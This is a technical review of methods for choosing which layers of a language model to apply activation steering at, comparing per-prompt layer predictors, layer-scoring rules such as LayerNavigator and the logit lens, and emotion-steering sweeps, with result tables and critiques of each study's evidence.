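Where to Steer has two parts. An existing text-embedding model from OpenAI turns the prompt into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a small network uses that vector to predict which layer to steer. Each behaviour has its own separately trained predictor.

For each of 400 training prompts, steerability was measured at every layer, and the best layer became the training label. Layers that were never best were dropped, which left about 24 of 32 layers in Llama and 35 of 40 in Qwen.

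On two sets of free-text questions, the predictors picked the exact best layer only about 40% to 45% of the time. But a layer ranked just below the best often works almost as well. When Gadgil and colleagues used each prompt's second-best or third-best layer, average steerability was still higher than at the fixed layer, though the fourth-best layer did worse.

That result led them to change the labels. For each prompt, they took the two or three best layers and used as the new label the one that was most often best across the whole set. This removed many rare labels, including four layers in one set that were each best for just one prompt. Predictors trained on the new labels were more accurate and steered better.

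Predicting a layer for each prompt adds little computing time. Training a predictor for CAA takes about 0.8 seconds, and using one adds less than a second per prompt. Gadgil and colleagues don't count the sweep as extra computation, since choosing a fixed layer requires one too. In Llama, however, the sweep takes 76,800 steered runs for each behaviour (400 prompts, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths). A developer who wants only the layer with the best average could probably find it with far fewer prompts.

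### Gains on new prompts

The fair comparison uses prompts the predictor was not trained on. Gadgil and colleagues also changed these prompts by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. The predictors were not trained on prompts with these additions. The table gives average steerability with CAA.

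| Prompts | Llama: fixed | Llama: predicted | Gain | Qwen: fixed | Qwen: predicted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| System message encourages | 1.422 | 1.821 | 28% | 1.427 | 1.685 | 18% |
| System message discourages | 1.503 | 1.902 | 27% | 1.143 | 1.472 | 29% |
| User message encourages | 1.140 | 1.674 | 47% | 1.295 | 1.454 | 12% |
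| User message discourages | 1.028 | 1.172 | 14% | 0.939 | 1.154 | 23% |

On unchanged prompts, the predictor achieved roughly a third of the oracle's gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. Some of the shortfall is luck that no predictor could reproduce, and some is real variation that a better predictor might capture, but the data don't show how much is due to each.

The share of prompts with positive steerability rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in Llama but only from 83.3% to 85.4% in Qwen. The gains persisted on the altered prompts, and for a few behaviours, using the predicted layers changed the average from negative to positive. These alterations are mild, though, since the questions keep the same format.

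Adapting the vector to each prompt helped more than adapting the layer. Gadgil and colleagues also tested Learn to Steer, an earlier method in which a small network predicts a steering vector for each prompt. At a fixed layer, it reached a steerability of 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen, higher than CAA with predicted layers. Adding layer prediction raised these figures by 13% and 10%.

The largest improvement came in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. CAA at a fixed layer barely worked, with a steerability of 0.229 and only 52.4% of prompts moving in the right direction. Using predicted layers raised these figures to 0.985 and 78.2%.

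Results on free-text answers were less consistent. For safe answers in Llama, average steerability rose from −0.045 to 0.857, but still only 55.9% of prompts had positive steerability. The truthfulness results for CAA are hard to use because the published averages are identical for Llama and Qwen, which looks like a copying error. GPT-5.5 rated the steered texts for fluency, repetition and coherence. Every average was above 4.5 out of 5, about the same as without steering, so distortion was low on these measures.

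### Several layers for each prompt

Gadgil and colleagues also tried steering at more than one predicted layer. With CAA on the multiple-choice questions, using the top two layers raised steerability to 1.746 in Llama and 2.094 in Qwen, and adding a third layer gave no further gain. But two vectors together make a larger change than one, so some of the improvement may come from stronger steering.

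Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, examined where such gains come from. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers, on six traits, using Yes or No questions, and measured how much the probability of the answer that fits the trait rose. For the main comparison they left out prompts where that probability was already at least 0.99, since steering could hardly improve them. This left 350 of 600 test prompts for Llama but only 120 for Aya.

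Scoring all 4,960 possible sets of three layers for each prompt gave the best result available with hindsight. A much simpler rule, which takes the three layers with the largest individual effects on the prompt, came close. Averaged over all test prompts, it fell short by at most about 2.6 percentage points for any trait. This is probably because the vectors at the effective middle layers point in similar directions, so one of these layers can often replace another.

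Calculating the individual effects requires knowing the right answer, so Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a network to predict the ranking from the prompt. They compared it with a simpler method that predicts whether the trait's answer is Yes or No, then uses one of two fixed sets of layers. The averages below are calculated from their results for the six traits, with three layers at full strength.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama: rise in points | Aya: rise in points |
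|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for each trait | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, one for each predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Predicted separately for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for another prompt with the same right answer | 29.0 | 14.9 |
| Best set for each prompt, with hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

In Llama, the two fixed sets did almost as well as a separate prediction for every prompt. In Aya, they did much better than the separate predictions, which were slightly worse than a single fixed set. Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that predicting the answer provides much of the benefit available in practice. This fits the bias Tan and colleagues found. If the vector at some layer pushes toward "Yes" whatever the question, the best layer depends on whether "Yes" is the right answer.

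The two fixed sets did cost more to find, taking 155 times as many test runs as the training data for the ranking network. With the same number of runs, they still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama. (Each trait counts twice because the researchers tested two strength settings.)

The fourth row of the table comes from a test of whether the best layers are specific to each prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each prompt with the best layers for a different prompt that had the same right answer. The prompt's own layers worked better for every trait in both models. This was close to inevitable, because that set had already been chosen as the best of all 4,960 on the same prompt, and the borrowed set was one of them. Nelwan and Wicaksono take the result as evidence that the choice of layers is specific to the prompt and more than a product of selection. The size of the difference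 is more informative. Borrowed layers kept about 89% of the rise in Llama and 68% in Aya, so at most about 11% and 32% of the rise is specific to a single prompt.

These results also suggest that the predictor in Where to Steer, which sees the question and both answers, could be learning which answer is the target and choosing a layer that favours it. Comparing the predictor with two fixed layers, one for each target answer, could rule this out, but comparing it with only one can't. Using two fixed layers is also simpler, so a developer with a Yes or No task should try that before training a layer predictor. Free text is harder, because there is no single word to predict.

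### How many layers to steer

The number of layers can vary between prompts too. Nelwan and Wicaksono start with the top-ranked layer and add the next one on the list until adding a layer raises the predicted answer's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, or until "Yes" and "No" together become much less likely, a sign that the output is breaking down. They use at most five layers if the model already gives the predicted answer a probability of at least one half, and at most three otherwise.

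This adaptive rule steered an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Across all test prompts, it raised the probability of the right answer by 8.8 points, about the same as the 8.6 points from always steering three layers.

The adaptive rule's benefit for fluency is much narrower. In Llama at full strength, it reduced the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 with three layers to 5.6, but all of that reduction came from one trait, the desire to create allies. For that trait, the rise fell from 45.4 to 20.1, and the steering effect also fell, from 15.9 points to 10.6. For the other five traits, perplexity was slightly higher with the adaptive rule.

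The total strength of the steering across layers explains many of the failures. Out of 2,400 tests, steering at a fixed set of the layers with the largest average effects turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones when the set had one layer and 249 when it had five. With four layers at full strength, it lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama by 4.0 points on average and raised perplexity by 143. When Nelwan and Wicaksono divided each vector by the square root of the number of layers, the same set raised the probability by 10.1 points and perplexity by 3.2.

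They did not rerun Where to Steer, so they do not claim to outperform it. They tested on one benchmark, with one prompt template for each model, and did not test whether the method transfers to other models or kinds of prompt. They did not search for the best combination of steering strength and number of layers. Their main score covers only the choice between "Yes" and "No", so it misses cases where a model gives the answer that fits a trait and then explains that it holds no such belief.

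## Predicting a good steering layer before any steering is run

A layer sweep for steering has to run the model again for every candidate layer, strength and test question, and even the layer predictors of Gadgil and colleagues needed a full sweep for their training labels. Scoring each layer from the hidden representations that researchers already record when they build a steering vector would take less computation. LayerNavigator, one of several such scores, gave about half the gain of the best fixed layer in one language model and very little in another. A score based on the logit lens found a nearly optimal layer for four of five simple tasks, but always steering at the second-to-last layer did about as well on most of them.

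### How well a layer separates the examples

Most of the scores start from two groups of examples, one with the property of interest and one without. The simplest approach, used in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), ranks layers by the accuracy of a linear probe and steers at the top few.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combine two criteria, discriminability (D) and consistency (C). The score for layer l is their sum:

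S_l = D_l + C_l

Discriminability measures how well the two groups of examples separate at a given layer. Consistency measures how closely the differences from individual pairs of examples line up with the overall steering vector. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 0) and (2, 0) at one layer, and (4, 3) and (0, −3) at another. The steering vector is the average difference, which is (2, 0) at both layers, but the first layer has higher consistency because both of its differences match that vector.

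The calculation needs no extra data and takes almost no time. It can also rank layers when several will be steered at once, a case where testing every combination is usually impractical.

*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compared LayerNavigator's choices with the best layer found by exhaustive search, for three personas in each of three models. With difference-of-means vectors, the choice was one or two layers from the best in eight of the nine cases and 23 layers away in the ninth. LayerNavigator was less reliable with vectors that follow the direction in which representations vary most, and four of those nine choices were 7 to 35 layers off.

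Le and Le then rebuilt the vectors from examples with small changes chosen to make steering fail, such as synonyms and misspellings. In Qwen3-14B, the layers chosen for difference-of-means vectors were now 9 to 17 layers from the best one. Everyday variation in wording would probably do less harm. The distance in layers also doesn't show how much of the steering effect is lost, since a neighbouring layer may work just as well or much worse.

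Nelwan and Wicaksono measured the effect of steering at LayerNavigator's top-ranked layer and at the best fixed layer for each of their six traits. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that fits the trait.

| Trait | Llama: no steering | Llama: LayerNavigator | Llama: best fixed layer | Aya: no steering | Aya: LayerNavigator | Aya: best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
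| Claiming consciousness | 81.7 | 84.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| Christianity | 68.9 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Creating allies | 81.2 | 81.7 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Maximising impact | 77.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.1 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 82.1 |
| Cognitive enhancement | 74.2 | 74.8 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| Average | 77.6 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 88.7 |

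In Llama, steering at the layer LayerNavigator chose gained 3.7 points on average, compared with 7.8 for the best fixed layer. In Aya, it gained 0.3 points, compared with 1.9, and three traits ended up below their starting point. The best fixed layer has an unfair advantage because Nelwan and Wicaksono chose it using the correct answers to the test prompts.

Their comparison with three layers is fairer because they chose the fixed sets on separate prompts. On the prompts with room for improvement, LayerNavigator's three layers raised the probability by 20.1 points in Llama and 0.6 in Aya. Using one fixed set for each trait raised it by 25.4 points in Llama and 15.9 in Aya, although finding those sets took an exhaustive search. LayerNavigator caused none of the severe fluency losses that some other methods did.

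### A threshold and a sign test

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use a pass mark instead of a ranking, and steer at every layer that reaches it. They sort prompts by whether the model already shows the behaviour, compute the difference of means at each layer, and then use that vector as a classifier on the same prompts. Its score is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

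Precision is the share of prompts labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive prompts that the classifier finds. A layer qualifies if F1 is above 0.7. For example, given 100 positive and 100 negative prompts, a classifier that labels 90 prompts positive, 70 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.78, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.74, so the layer qualifies.

This test is lenient because a classifier that labels every prompt positive can pass it. Such a classifier has an F1 of 0.67 if the groups are equal in size, but 0.75, which passes, if 60% of the prompts are positive. A measure that gives both groups equal weight would avoid this problem.

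On Gemma-2-2B, steering performance began to decline when Vogels and colleagues raised the threshold above about 0.8, because fewer layers qualified. The complete method corrected an average of 70% of unwanted answers in that model, compared with 39% for CAA at a strength of 1. But the method also adjusts the steering strength for each token, so the comparison doesn't show how much the layer rule helped relative to using a fixed layer.

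Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, look at signs instead. A layer qualifies if the averages of the two groups fall on opposite sides of zero along a direction d:

(μ₊ · d) · (μ₋ · d) < 0

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average representations of the two groups at that layer. Dang and Ngo use the same d for every layer. They compute a difference of means at each layer and choose as d the one most similar, on average, to the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the groups overlapped near zero in the early layers, lay on opposite sides of zero in the middle layers, and moved closer together in the late layers.

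The rule can reject a layer that separates the two groups of prompts well. For example, it accepts averages of 2 and −1, whose product is −2, but rejects averages of 9 and 3, whose product is 27, even though they are twice as far apart. A feature shared by all the prompts can push both averages to the same side of zero. Requiring opposite signs makes some sense for Dang and Ngo's method, which rotates representations around the zero point, but less for adding a steering vector. Their main experiments change both how the rotation works and which layers are chosen, so they don't isolate the rule's gain over a fixed layer.

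### How far the examples agree

The score in Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measures only agreement. ("Rank-1" means steering with a single vector.) For each contrast between a prompt that calls for the concept and one that calls for its opposite, they record the difference v_i at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. The score is

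alignment = average of cos(v_i, v_j) over all pairs i < j

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the alignment is 1 at the first layer and −0.6 at the second.

One experiment tested 20 concepts, including apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, with 500 differences for each. An automated search then looked for the best combination of layer and strength, using a language model to score how strongly each answer expressed the concept and how coherent it was. Searching all layers took 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of the best score found. Restricting the search to the 15 best-aligned layers reduced this to 8.2 trials and changed the final score by only 0.16 points out of 100.

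The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these cases, the layers with good agreement at the end of the prompt differed from those with good agreement during the answer. Robertson and colleagues compute the steering vector from the answer, so the prompt was probably the wrong place to measure agreement in those cases. They can check for this mismatch in advance and search more layers when they find it.

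The method saves search time. The main comparison is with a search of all layers, so it doesn't show a gain over using a fixed layer. Searching any 15 layers should be faster than searching all of them, and 15 layers are more than half of Gemma-2-2B. Comparing the method with a search of 15 middle layers would show how much of the saving comes from alignment.

The same differences also indicate how difficult a concept will be to steer:

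granularity = average cosine within the same question / average cosine over all pairs

A high ratio means the contrasts agree on any one question but point in different directions from question to question, so no single vector suits all the questions. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and take more trials (0.44).

### Scoring layers with the logit lens

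Billa starts from the output instead of from two groups of examples. The Linear Accessibility Profile scores a layer by the accuracy of the logit lens:

A(l) = share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first at layer l

The idea is that a steering vector should work at layers where the model's final step can already decode the concept. The first test used five tasks on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. For each task, Billa chose a target word, such as "November" for sequences, and computed a difference-of-means vector between the prompts with that answer and all the others. Billa then ran the model on the other prompts, adding the vector at one layer at a time, and measured how much the target word's probability rose.

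The last two columns of the table give the correlation, across layers, between lens accuracy and that rise.

| Task | Example | Highest lens accuracy | Correlation | After controlling for depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, | 71% (layer 24) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 5 = | 69% (layer 23) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Word transformation | The opposite of hot is | 51% (layer 24) | 0.87 | 0.81 |
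| Analogy | hot is to cold as big is to | 45% (layer 24) | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Geography | Paris is the capital of | 28% (layer 25) | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| All five together | | | 0.78 | 0.51 |

Lens accuracy and steering effect both rise toward the output, so they would be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. Controlling for depth tests whether layers with unusually high accuracy for their depth also have unusually large effects for their depth. With this control, the correlation is weaker but remains statistically significant except in geography.

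However, the adjustment removes only a straight-line trend. Both quantities stay near zero for most of the network and then rise steeply, so they will still be correlated after that trend is removed. The first column also uses rank correlation while the second correlates the values themselves, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.51 doesn't measure the effect of depth exactly.

A second part of the profile gives more reason for caution. Billa measured how strongly the output reacts to a small random disturbance at each layer:

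noise sensitivity = average of ‖f(h + αε) − f(h)‖ / α

Here f is the rest of the network, ε is a random direction of length 1, and α is 1% of the length of h. This measure doesn't use the right answer, yet its correlation with the steering effect was stronger than that of lens accuracy in three of the five tasks, reaching −0.99 in arithmetic. The correlation is negative because steering worked best where sensitivity was low. Much of the apparent success of either measure may therefore come from how close the layer is to the output.

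### The recommended layer and the best layer

Billa also steered at all 26 layers to find the best one for each task. The table compares that layer with the one that has the highest lens accuracy. The last three columns give each choice's steering effect as a share of the best layer's effect.

| Task | Best layer | Highest lens accuracy | Effect at that layer | Effect at layer 24 | Effect at the probe's best layer |
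|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 79% | 40% |

In four tasks, steering at the layer the lens selected had practically the full effect. In geography, the lens selected the last layer, where steering did almost nothing. Billa considers that layer anomalous and excludes it from a second comparison, in which the layer selected for geography also reaches 100%.

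Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, is a much simpler rule and nearly as good. It requires no measurement and gives between 79% and 100% of the best effect. The two rules' results differ only on arithmetic and geography. The steering vectors are also weak evidence for analogies and word transformations, because only three analogy prompts and four word-transformation prompts had the target word as their answer.

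Choosing a layer with the lens works much better than using the middle layer, a common default, where steering had almost no effect on any of the five tasks. Billa estimates that the lens adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the prompts once, so it takes about 30 times less compute than a full search in a 32-layer model. The recommended layer isn't always the second-to-last. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, the lens identified layer 13. Adding a vector at that layer changed "London" to "Paris", while adding one at layer 8 had no effect.

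### Which concepts can be steered at all

Billa's strongest correlations concern whether a concept can be steered at any layer, rather than which layer to steer. Comparing the original tasks gave no clear answer because they differ in format and number of possible answers. Billa therefore built 25 controlled families, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and about 88 prompts per answer. Of these, 24 were usable in Gemma and 23 in the other four models. For each family, Billa compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer.

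| Model | Correlation, all usable families | Correlation, families with lens accuracy above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The second column reports the more demanding test. Many families have both a lens accuracy and a steering effect near zero, which produces a high correlation even if the score cannot rank the concepts that do respond. In the two models with the lowest figures, the score ranks those concepts only moderately well.

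Billa suggests that steering will have a negligible effect if the highest lens accuracy is below 5%, and will probably work if it is above 10%. In Gemma, lens accuracy for parity (even or odd) reached 27%, yet steering raised the target word's probability by less than one percentage point. The vector that separated even from odd numbers did not point toward the word "odd". When Billa passed the vector through the model's final step, more than 13,000 words ranked above "odd".

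Developers can use this test to drop concepts that are unlikely to respond to steering before a sweep, and they can run it on a small model first. Lens accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted, with a correlation of 0.85, which concepts would respond in Llama-3.1-8B. But these results don't test the choice of layer, because they include only the best layer for each family.

### Does a probe's failure count against the separation rules?

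Billa's trained probes were more than 93% accurate even at the early layers where steering had no effect. This is a problem for any rule that ranks layers by probe accuracy, because if every layer scores above 93%, the ranking depends on small and possibly accidental differences. As the last column of the earlier table shows, steering at the layer with the highest probe accuracy gave 1% of the best effect for sequences but 87% for arithmetic.

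The accuracy figure may be less impressive than it looks, because the probes apparently had to separate prompts with the target answer from all the others, and those groups were very unequal in size. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November", so a classifier that never chose "November" would be right 98% of the time. The same strategy would be right for 90% of the geography prompts and 88% of the arithmetic prompts. Averaging the accuracies for the two groups might have shown larger differences between layers.

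The newer rules partly escape the objection. A probe in Gemma-2-2B can use any combination of 2,304 numbers and can pick up a difference that is irrelevant to steering. The rules of Vogels and colleagues and of Dang and Ngo look along a single direction, either the steering vector itself or one chosen to represent all the layers. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, also use a single direction, with a score called the discriminability index. In its usual form, this is

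d' = (m₊ − m₋) / s

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the steering vector and s is the typical spread within a group. The index identified the best layer for five sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour in Gemma-2-9B. That is better support than a probe's accuracy offers, though it comes from a single model.

Balancing the answers in the examples can also help. When the target answer is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, the answer word alone can't separate the two groups of examples. The groups separate only after the model has combined the answer with the question, which takes some layers. This may be why the earliest layers tend not to have the highest difference-of-means scores.

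However, all these scores describe what a layer contains without accounting for how later layers use it. In Billa's one behavioural test, on refusal, steering worked best at the layers where the groups separated most clearly, but had no useful effect at early layers with 65% to 88% separation. A low threshold could select these early layers. In Aya, LayerNavigator's score also chose layers where steering did little or slightly reduced the intended effect.

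### Effect per unit of collateral change

Billa combines the intended effect and the distortion in a single figure:

efficiency = rise in the target word's probability / KL divergence on unrelated prompts

For sequences, efficiency was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the recommended layer and 0.09 at layer 13. Across concepts, lens accuracy correlated with efficiency in three models, with coefficients of 0.63 to 0.65.

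The ratio can distinguish between vectors that look similar on effect alone. These three examples come from Gemma's controlled families.

| Family | Rise in probability | KL | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 |
| Mammal or bird | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 |
| Even or odd | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 |

The vector for mammals and birds has a somewhat smaller effect than the one for continents but disturbs other answers far less. The last row shows a weakness of the efficiency measure, because the vector for even and odd numbers is useless but scores as well as the continent vector by changing almost nothing. A developer should therefore set a minimum effect and compare efficiency only among the layers that reach it.

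Efficiency also depends on the steering strength. For small changes, the rise in probability is roughly proportional to the strength, while KL grows with its square, so halving the strength roughly doubles the efficiency at the same layer and in the same direction. Vectors from different layers have different lengths, so a fair comparison would adjust the strength so that every layer has the same target effect, then compare KL. This adjustment could change the results considerably, because the correlation between a vector's length and its KL across concepts was 0.96.

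Testing on unrelated prompts also misses some damage. A vector for "Paris" may hardly affect a prompt about cooking but make the model answer "Paris" to every question about a city. Testing on prompts about neighbouring subjects, like those used to test edited facts, would detect this.

### Choosing a word or changing a behaviour

In most of Billa's tasks, the best layer leaves very little of the network to run. In Gemma-2-2B, only one layer comes between layer 24 and the final step. Billa explains the results with the approximation

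C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

where C is the final step, h the representation and v the steering vector. If C(v) gives the target word a high score, adding v makes that word more likely. Suppose "November" has a probability of 2%, and the vector adds 3 to its logit without changing any others. Its odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises to 29%. A programmer could get the same result by adding 3 to that logit directly, without steering any layer.

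Several of Billa's findings fit this account. The target word's score under C(v) correlates with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for the remaining layers' effect, predicted the best layer less well than the plain logit lens. It found the best layer in geography, but its choices gave 88%, 47%, 8% and −2% of the best effect in the other tasks. When Billa steered Gemma from "London" toward "Paris", the prompt "The capital of England is" produced "Paris, the capital of France is Paris". The model repeated the favoured word, with no sign that steering had changed its information about England.

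Steering at the last layer had almost no effect in geography or arithmetic, which doesn't fit this account, because it should be the most direct way to change a word's score. The cause may be technical, since some software returns the last layer's representation only after the final normalization, which would give the vector the wrong scale. A simple control to test the whole account would be to replace the steering vector with the target word's own row of the unembedding matrix, scaled to the same length. If that worked equally well at layers 22 to 24, the examples used to build the vector would have contributed little beyond the choice of word.

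Tone and conduct usually have no single target word. An apathetic answer can begin with almost anything, so there is no particular word to look for with the lens. Even when a behaviour is tested with one-word answers, the later layers may have to do more than promote one word. Tan and colleagues steered Llama at layer 13 of 32 on balanced questions, where a vector can't succeed by favouring one word. The remaining layers have to work out which answer fits the behaviour, and there must be enough of them to do so.

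In experiments on style, layers before the very end also worked best. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a small test of layers 12, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 25 in Qwen3.5-4B, using four prompts about descriptive writing and workplace messages. Layers 18 to 24 gave the best combination of visible change and fluent text, and the others tended to be weaker or less stable. No layer was best for every prompt and style, and the developers chose layer 21. Robertson and colleagues also found that the best layers differed between concepts.

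Billa acknowledges that the main remaining task is to test the method on longer answers. Billa proposes adding up the probabilities of all the words that fit a concept or, for properties such as sentiment, comparing whole distributions of words. Billa also cites research that found emotion representations concentrated in the middle-to-late layers, but that is a much broader region than the last few layers of Gemma. In the controlled family closest to tone, positive or negative sentiment, lens accuracy peaked at 13%, above the threshold at which Billa says steering should work, but the largest effect at any layer was a rise of only 1.9 percentage points.

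For tone or conduct, it is therefore safer to follow Robertson and colleagues, who use a score to shorten the list of layers and then steer at each remaining layer to find the best one.

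## Steering emotion: the layer read best and the layer steered best

Emotion is a good test of layer choice for cases where there is no single word to promote. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise emotions at each layer of three models, then steered at each layer. In the model they studied most closely, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, where steering had no measurable effect. Steering worked best seven layers earlier. They conclude that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to steer, and that developers should steer between about half and three quarters of the way through the network. Their results are evidence against simply choosing the layer with the highest probe score, but the evidence that one range of layers suits every model is weak.

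### Measuring reading and steering

The three models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, accept text, sound and images and process them all through one stack of layers. Wang and colleagues collected 375 examples of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, with 25 for each combination of emotion and medium. At each layer, they averaged the hidden representations over an example's tokens and trained a linear probe to classify the emotion. Their reading score for Qwen is the probes' accuracy on text after training on sound or images, which is a demanding test. The probes classified about 56% of the texts correctly, compared with 20% by chance.

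For steering, they computed a separate direction v at each layer. They took the difference of means between emotional and neutral examples, removed the two directions along which the whole set of examples varied most, and scaled the result to length 1. They then added it in proportion to the representation's own length:

h' = h + α · ‖h‖ · v

In the main tests, α was 0.12, so the added vector was 12% as long as the representation. A representation of length 50 received a vector of length 6, and one of length 200 received a vector of length 24. Scaling the vector this way avoids the uneven steering strength that a fixed multiplier produces across layers.

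The steered model wrote up to 80 tokens for each neutral prompt, and a separate emotion classifier estimated the probability that the text expressed the target emotion. The steering effect is the rise in that probability compared with unsteered text. Wang and colleagues repeated each condition with a random direction of the same length, to measure how much any disturbance of that size would change the score.

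### The sweep in Qwen2.5-Omni

Qwen2.5-Omni has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The sweep steered one layer at a time toward each of three emotions at two strengths, using 20 prompts and five random seeds, for a total of 16,800 texts. The table gives the best layer for each emotion at the higher strength.

| Emotion | Best single layer | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 18 | 0.194 |
| Anger | 17 | 0.079 |
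| Sadness | 20 | 0.040 |

Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The curve for sadness was less stable than the others and had another peak at layer 5 when the steering was weaker.

The joy results are the most reliable. Steering at four layers at once raised GPT-5.5's joy rating of texts from 150 prompts by 0.246, while a random direction changed it by −0.007. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the classifier's for joy, but only 0.19 for anger. Its ratings for anger and sadness each rose by just 0.02, so the exact peaks for those two emotions deserve little weight.

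### How large is the gap?

Wang and colleagues emphasise a 26-fold difference between steering the middle-to-late layers and steering the layer with the best probe score. They compared the two using one emotion, joy, and 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Rise in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
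| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The ratio of 0.549 to 0.021 is 26, but it compares steering four layers with steering one. Between the two single layers, 18 and 27, the ratio is about seven. In absolute terms, the number of layers explains more of the gap than their position does, although Wang and colleagues argue the reverse. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to the probability of joy, and steering three more layers adds another 0.40, about three quarters of the total gain. Steering four late layers, or layer 18 alone at a higher strength, would have made a fairer comparison.

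The sevenfold figure is uncertain too. The effect at layer 27 is so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly change the ratio, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. The larger sweep found a rise of 0.194 at layer 18 from 100 texts, so the effect there is probably real. But 0.194 was the highest of 28 results, so chance may have inflated it.

Steering toward joy also made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, raising perplexity from 5.62 to 8.39, an increase of 49%. GPT-5.5's fluency score fell by only 0.03. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 16% to 18%, a difference well within noise. But a model that solves only 16% of the problems has little accuracy to lose, so this is a weak test of whether steering harms reasoning. These results are for one steering setting, and the comparison of layers covers only the intended effect.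 A layer with a slightly smaller effect might distort the model much less.

### Reading and steering peaks in three models

For each model, the next table compares the layer with the best probe score and the layer with the largest steering effect. The numbers in brackets are normalized depths. The final column shows the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers.

| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Distance | Correlation |
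|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to call reading and steering separate if the correlation was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met the distance criterion and none met the correlation criterion, so the results satisfy the rule. But the researchers made distance the main criterion only after the correlation in Qwen had missed the limit, and the positive correlations mean that layers with better probe scores tended to steer better.

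The distance between two peaks can also mislead if one curve is nearly flat at the top. In Qwen, the probe reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked. If the probe's best accuracy was about 56%, it improved by less than three percentage points between layer 20 and its peak at layer 27, or three or four of the 125 texts. A developer who chose the earliest layer within 5% of the best probe score would have picked layer 20, the best layer for steering.

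Wang and colleagues call the band from 0.48 to 0.74 an architectural invariant, although they also describe it as a regularity rather than a universal law. The edges of the band are simply the lowest and highest of the three steering peaks. If three peaks fell at random depths, the chance that they would all lie within a range of width r is

P = 3r² − 2r³

For r = 0.26, this is about 0.17. The calculation assumes that every depth is equally likely. Since the first and last layers often steer poorly, three unrelated peaks would probably land close together more often than that.

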